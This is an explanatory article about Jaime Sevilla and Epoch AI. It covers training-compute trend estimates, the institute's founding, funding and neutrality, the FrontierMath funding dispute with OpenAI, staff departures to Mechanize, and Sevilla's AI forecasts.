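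The starting dates of the eras are harder to defend. Many people date the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to AlexNet's victory in an image-recognition contest in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010. By then, researchers had trained networks on graphics chips and built some about as deep as AlexNet, and speech-recognition researchers were starting to adopt deep learning. The choice hardly affects the result, since the doubling time from 2012 is also about 5.7 months.

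The large-scale era is the most doubtful of the three. The researchers picked the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They named 13 systems, including the image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably be classified either way. Looser thresholds lengthened the doubling time only slightly, to at most 11.6 months. But this test assumes there are two groups and only changes the threshold between them. The data also fit a single trend that slowed after 2017.

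Sevilla and colleagues favoured two trends because a single trend had predicted later developments badly and because they saw a sharp rise in funding. They cited rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. However, they wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. In the podcast interview, Sevilla called the paper exploratory and said the figure he most wanted listeners to remember was the six-month doubling time.

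### Later figures and Anthropic's correction

Later data supported that figure. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) used an expanded database and found that training compute grew four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a similar rate for the most advanced models. The 2022 paper had found growth of only about 2.3 times a year for large-scale models, a slowdown that the researchers said might be noise.

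By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covered more than 3,000 models and showed that training compute had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

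These later estimates rely more on guesswork, because leading companies now usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

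In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his guess that the Claude Opus 4 models were trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had inferred their size partly from Anthropic's prices and had assumed that its chips ran more efficiently than he now thought likely. He lowered his estimate of active parameters per token from 650 billion to 450 billion, and of training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60.

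With his old numbers, the formula for counting operations gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the new ones, it gives about 7 × 10²⁵, which is roughly a quarter as much and under Anthropic's limit. Errors in model size matter especially because Nesov assumed a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large would need four times the compute.

Kaplan's statement does not mention Epoch AI or give a figure for each model, so it does not show how accurate the institute's estimates are, but it suggests that outsiders' errors tend to go in the same direction. The random adjustments in the 2022 paper allowed for errors that partly cancel out, but not for a shared bias. Even so, the estimated growth rate is fairly robust. If compute appeared to grow fivefold a year for six years, and the last estimate was four times too high, the true rate would still be about fourfold a year.

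Errors in individual estimates matter more for regulation, because the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI both set stricter rules for models above a certain amount of training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

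McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, so compute was a less accurate guide to progress than outsiders had expected. This is a more basic problem for the 2022 paper, which used compute as a measurable stand-in for progress in machine learning. Sevilla already knew that algorithms mattered too, and in the podcast interview he attributed roughly half of past progress to them and half to compute.

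### Founding Epoch AI

In 2022 the compute paper was popular enough that Sevilla sought philanthropic funding. At its first retreat that April, the group decided to become an organisation and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. In machine learning, an epoch is one full pass through the training data. Sevilla had wanted to lead a research group since his summer at the Future of Humanity Institute. He was now doing so five years earlier than he had expected, and he was slightly nervous that he had taken on too much.

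There were seven founders:

- Sevilla, the director, brought his experience of forecasting technology.
- Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director, studied the economics of computing. He had worked at MIT's Future Tech Lab and led strategy at the forecasting website Metaculus.
- Lennart Heim worked out what the findings meant for AI policy. He was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- Villalobos had studied mathematics and computer science and worked as a software engineer.
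- Hobbhahn, from the University of Tübingen, had run the tests of chip utilisation and worked on models of when advanced AI might arrive.
- Anson Ho had studied physics at St Andrews and wrote explanations of other researchers' forecasting models.
- Edu Roldán, a software developer, helped to maintain the website and with other programming.

Epoch AI announced itself in June 2022. It had no legal entity of its own, so the research organisation Rethink Priorities acted as its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and taking legal responsibility for it. Davidson and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson were advisers. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum originally mentioned MIT, but the team removed the mention because it had worked only with individual researchers there and could not imply a partnership with the university.

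The founders wanted to find out when and how transformative AI would be developed, and to help make AI forecasting its own research field. They planned to collect data on machine learning over the previous two decades, explain the trends and extend them into the future. They also planned to build forecasting models with methods from economics and statistics, using numbers from the trends. The models would in turn help them decide which trends were most worth studying. The team planned to hire two to four full-time staff that summer, on salaries of $60,000 to $80,000.

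One reader of the announcement worried that the research could do harm by making people more enthusiastic about building larger models. The Economist had already featured the group's work under the heading "The blessings of scale". A team member replied that they had dropped projects or removed information at least three times because of such concerns. But he thought big companies already had huge incentives to build larger models, so talking about the trend was unlikely to make them invest much more. He also thought people working on AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these issues openly and would benefit from seeing the best available estimates. His argument is more convincing about companies such as OpenAI, which had published its own compute trend four years earlier, than about investors and governments that were only beginning to pay attention.

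## Leading Epoch AI since 2022

Sevilla has led Epoch AI since it began, at first as director. In April 2026, Epoch AI's team page listed him as Executive Director, and by June he was Chief Executive Officer. Over the same period, María de la Lama went from Head of Operations to Chief Operating Officer, the title listed in her staff profile, Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. The institute does not appear to have announced either change or given a reason. Since both changes happened at about the same time, it may simply have renamed its senior posts.

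### Staff, board and money

After its first year, the institute, then called Epoch, had 13 staff doing the work of nine full-time employees. It has since roughly doubled in size, mostly with money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Staff | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 founders | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | 13, some part-time | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | 13 in June | $4.1 million |
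| 2025 | 21 full-time | $8.6 million |
| 2026 | 23 in April | $26.1 million by October |

The grant totals come from Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed total. Nearly half of that came in a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The date of the $4.1 million grant is uncertain, since Epoch AI gives April 2024 and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives February 2025.

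Epoch AI raised $7 million in 2024, including from paid work, and spent $3 million, according to its *2024 Impact Report*. For 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million and spending $5 million. It had hoped to have 27 full-time staff by the end of that year but had 21. It completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations during the year, and its clients included Google DeepMind, xAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the UK's AI Security Institute.

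Rethink Priorities, the fiscal sponsor, held Epoch AI's money until early 2025, when the institute became an independent US non-profit with its own board. The board has four members: Sevilla, de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Sevilla and de la Lama run Epoch AI, while Davidson and Cotra have worked for its main funder, Coefficient Giving. The funder also relies on Epoch AI's research. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told Epoch AI that its reports often supplied numbers for an analysis of AI timelines, which matter greatly to the grantmaker's strategy.

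Of the seven founders, only Sevilla, Anson Ho and Edu Roldán were still on the team page in April 2026. Sevilla's recent co-authors include Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, who is in charge of data and trends.

### The case for neutral evidence

In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch*, published in June 2025, Sevilla described his aims for the institute. He argued that by default a few people inside AI companies know most of what is happening, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get a limited and delayed view. He thought people would make better decisions on average if everyone knew more, although he did not expect to agree with every decision.

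This is why Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies. If a government were considering a compute threshold like the EU's, the institute might estimate how many developers the rules would affect and add that the government would have to raise the threshold over time to keep that number small. But it would not advise for or against the rules. Its staff disagree about whether faster AI progress would be good for the world, and the institute takes no position.

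Sevilla's role model for this was William Nordhaus, the economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change. He told Henshall that Nordhaus "set the basis for rigorous study and thoughtful action guided by evidence". Epoch AI's closest equivalent to Nordhaus's climate model is GATE, a model of the whole economy. Sevilla and eight co-authors released it in March 2025. In GATE, investment in chips and research lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model can produce explosive growth, with more than a fifth of the world's yearly output going back into AI. However, Epoch AI has not yet calibrated it with real-world data, so for now it is better for exploring disagreements than for making predictions. The comparison with Nordhaus is also limited, because he used his model to argue for a specific policy, a carbon tax.

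Filan, in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview from October 2024, asked Sevilla about the concern raised at Epoch AI's launch that its work could speed up AI. Sevilla agreed that this was true "to an extent", but said that companies already knew much of what Epoch AI published. He saw a trade-off in which AI might advance somewhat faster but everyone would be better prepared for it. He was also unsure how fast AI should advance, since more capable systems might help researchers make AI safe.

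His point about what companies already know is weaker than it seems. Later in the interview, he agreed that Epoch AI might understand the overall trends better than the companies did, because they concentrate on details. If so, the companies can learn from Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was comparing the capabilities of its own unreleased models with a method it had developed with Epoch AI. The method combines scores from different benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do.

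Epoch AI's investments raise another question about its neutrality. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an institute that publishes forecasts of AI growth a financial interest in that growth.

### FrontierMath

The most serious dispute about the institute's independence concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, after working with more than 70 mathematicians. Secrecy was meant to stop developers from training their models on the answers. The contributors signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email.

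On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had managed less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. On the same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI had not publicly disclosed OpenAI's involvement before then.

In January 2025, a contractor using the name Meemi complained about this in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many contributors had not known about the funding, and Meemi had heard that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. According to AI News, Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they did not know about OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part.

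Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director, replied with an apology. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing who paid for the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to most of it. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material.

On 23 January, Sevilla and Besiroglu published a fuller account, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 launch.

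The account also showed that, contrary to the impression left by the apology, the contract had required OpenAI's permission for a public announcement but had not stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI was therefore responsible for leaving most of them uninformed. Besiroglu said that the institute had told some mathematicians that an AI company was providing funding, without naming it. In June, Sevilla wrote that it had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. Their statements do not quite agree on whether anyone was told OpenAI's name, but both men called the failure to tell everyone a mistake.

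The set of 50 problems was supposed to allow an independent check of o3's score, but the economist Paul Romer, a 2018 Nobel laureate, did not believe it could. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* (2025), he pointed out that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems once it had them, which no other company could do. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine and that the company had no incentive to lie. Romer replied that a brief deception can benefit a company if it helps the company dominate a market.

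Romer showed that the 50 problems could not rule out deliberate cheating. The problems could still reveal whether a model had learned the solutions OpenAI held, which is the more likely problem if a company is careless rather than dishonest. Neither Romer nor the other critics had evidence that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark.

Some forum users worried more that a developer able to run a difficult test whenever it liked could try out many small models and keep the changes that raised the score. The verbal promise did not clearly cover this use, which would help the developer improve its models even if it never trained on the problems. Contributors who may have thought they were building a warning system for dangerous AI would then have helped to speed up its development. Another user agreed that Epoch AI had made a mistake, but thought the public benefit of knowing how good AI was at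 mathematics probably outweighed this risk.

Sevilla later promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer companies equal access, and tell contributors who was paying. These promises did not apply to Tier 4, a harder set of 50 FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. Epoch AI kept back 20 of those problems.

A newer project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids much of the difficulty because it uses questions that no mathematician has solved, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance. A computer can check any proposed solution. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. OpenAI remained a client in 2026, paying for work on the software that checks the solutions and for an audit of FrontierMath's data.

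The benchmark also tracked progress, as intended. In 2024, the experts Epoch AI interviewed expected AI to need several years to solve problems like the hardest in the original set. By January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 unpublished problems in the harder Tier 4.

### The departures to Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that creates data for training AI to do people's jobs. A month earlier, all three had published the GATE report with Sevilla. According to Sevilla, four people left Epoch AI for Mechanize, including Besiroglu.

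Sevilla responded that Epoch AI was not a company incubator, but that staff would naturally sometimes leave to pursue their own ideas. He pointed out that Marius Hobbhahn, another founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. He thought the institute should employ people with different beliefs about AI for as long as their work fitted its mission, and then part ways. He added that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch AI, it might negotiate a fair price with them.

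A reader of the version that Epoch AI posted on LessWrong thought the departures undermined the institute's whole purpose. Sevilla believed that better information leads to better decisions, but the reader thought three people who knew far more about AI than most had made "an incredibly bad decision". The reader also recalled that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

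Sevilla had claimed only that decisions would improve on average, so one case cannot refute him. But it does show that people who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether to help it improve. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had worked from the same evidence for years, yet Hobbhahn went on to study the dangers of advanced AI while Besiroglu tried to automate work. Donors also have a practical reason for concern, because an institute funded to inform the public had trained the founders of an automation company. Sevilla's fair price would compensate Epoch AI for any work it sold but would not address that concern.

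### Sevilla's views on AI timelines and risk

Sevilla's own forecasts start from the growth of training compute. In the 2024 interview, he estimated that it grew about fourfold a year and tried to explain why this growth was so steady. Chips gave only about 35% more computation for the same money each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly a fifth of the total growth, and most of the rest came from companies spending more. He suspected that they increased the size of their models gradually because a failed training run is expensive and they learn from each run how to manage a larger one. Companies also benefit from waiting, since better algorithms and chips let them do more with the same budget. He compared this to the race to sequence human DNA, in which a project that started later with better technology overtook an earlier one.

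He was much less certain about how much compute it would take to build AI that could replace human scientists. His lower limit was 10²⁶ FLOP, because companies had almost reached that level and he did not think such AI was imminent. He considered an upper limit of 10⁴⁰ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to rerun human evolution, but thought this was too high. He ended up with a roughly even spread between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

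He also expected the largest training runs to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade and then grow more slowly. Taken literally, these figures imply about a 30% chance of reaching the necessary compute by then, since 10²⁹ is three of the ten orders of magnitude from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶. Sevilla warned against taking such numbers very seriously. In June 2024, his colleagues' personal forecasts for transformative AI ranged from a decade to a century away, although one of the institute's models gave a 50% chance by 2033.

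He told Filan that he was "just very confused" about risk at the time. He thought governments were mostly responding sensibly to short-term dangers, but he found it harder to think about humans losing control of AI. On some days he thought society would benefit from more time, and on others he thought it should accept the risk and go somewhat faster.

In September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman recorded a podcast forecasting AI progress to 2040. They discussed the automation of coding and economic growth of 10% a year, and considered the period after 2035 extremely uncertain. Sevilla had earlier put current growth at about 3% a year, which doubles the economy in about 23 years. Growth of 10% would shorten that to just over seven.

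Late 2026 is too early to judge most of these forecasts, but some of the reasoning behind them can already be checked. In 2024, Sevilla predicted that a shortage of human-written text would not stop progress. He suggested that developers could have models attempt mathematics and programming problems, where answers can be checked, and train new models on the correct solutions. The reasoning models that followed were trained in much this way, and Epoch AI credits them with helping to accelerate progress in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the institute's index of AI capabilities in November 2026. Its score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

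His compute forecast is harder to assess. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP would take a training run 200 times the size of Grok 4's, or just under four years of fourfold annual growth. But Bogaart and colleagues also found that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter was growing only about 2.5 times a year. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, their share of the world's AI chips would be about 6.5 times as large after four years. That supports Sevilla's view that growth must eventually slow, and it might slow before 2030.

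Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models puts some of the world's most capable models below the bottom of Sevilla's range. This does not refute the range, because he was estimating what it would take to replace human scientists. Sevilla had already seen that a more capable model does not always use more training compute. In September 2025, he and three colleagues explained that GPT-5 had used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. They expected GPT-6 to reverse this.

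### Profits and the shortage of computing capacity

In more recent articles, Sevilla has focused more on the cost of using AI and the supply of chips to run it. With Denain and Ho, he estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough computing capacity to deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", though only for a narrow set of tasks. He also studied whether developers could get round limits on electricity supply by spreading a training run over many sites. With Anton Troynikov, he worked through an example using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. They judged that companies would probably build individual data centres of several gigawatts first.

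In January 2026, Sevilla, Hannah Petrovic and Ho used GPT-5 as a case study in *Can AI companies become profitable?* Looking at a single model is useful because a company can earn more from a model than it spends running it and still lose money overall, if a newer model replaces it before the income has covered its development cost. This can be hard to see in annual accounts, which combine income from current models with the cost of developing the next ones.

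In May 2026, Sevilla and Emberson wrote *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which compared the world's capacity for running AI models with demand for tokens and found that demand appeared to be growing much faster. Seven months earlier, Sevilla had thought digital workers were limited mainly by the range of tasks AI could do. A chip shortage would limit them too, and companies would have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

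How severe the shortage becomes depends partly on how supply is measured. In November, Bogaart and colleagues introduced an index of how well chips run models, because this performance can improve much more than raw calculating speed suggests. An estimate based on raw speed could therefore understate the growth in supply. Companies can also respond to a shortage by raising prices or using smaller models, so demand may not keep growing at the rate the two authors observed.
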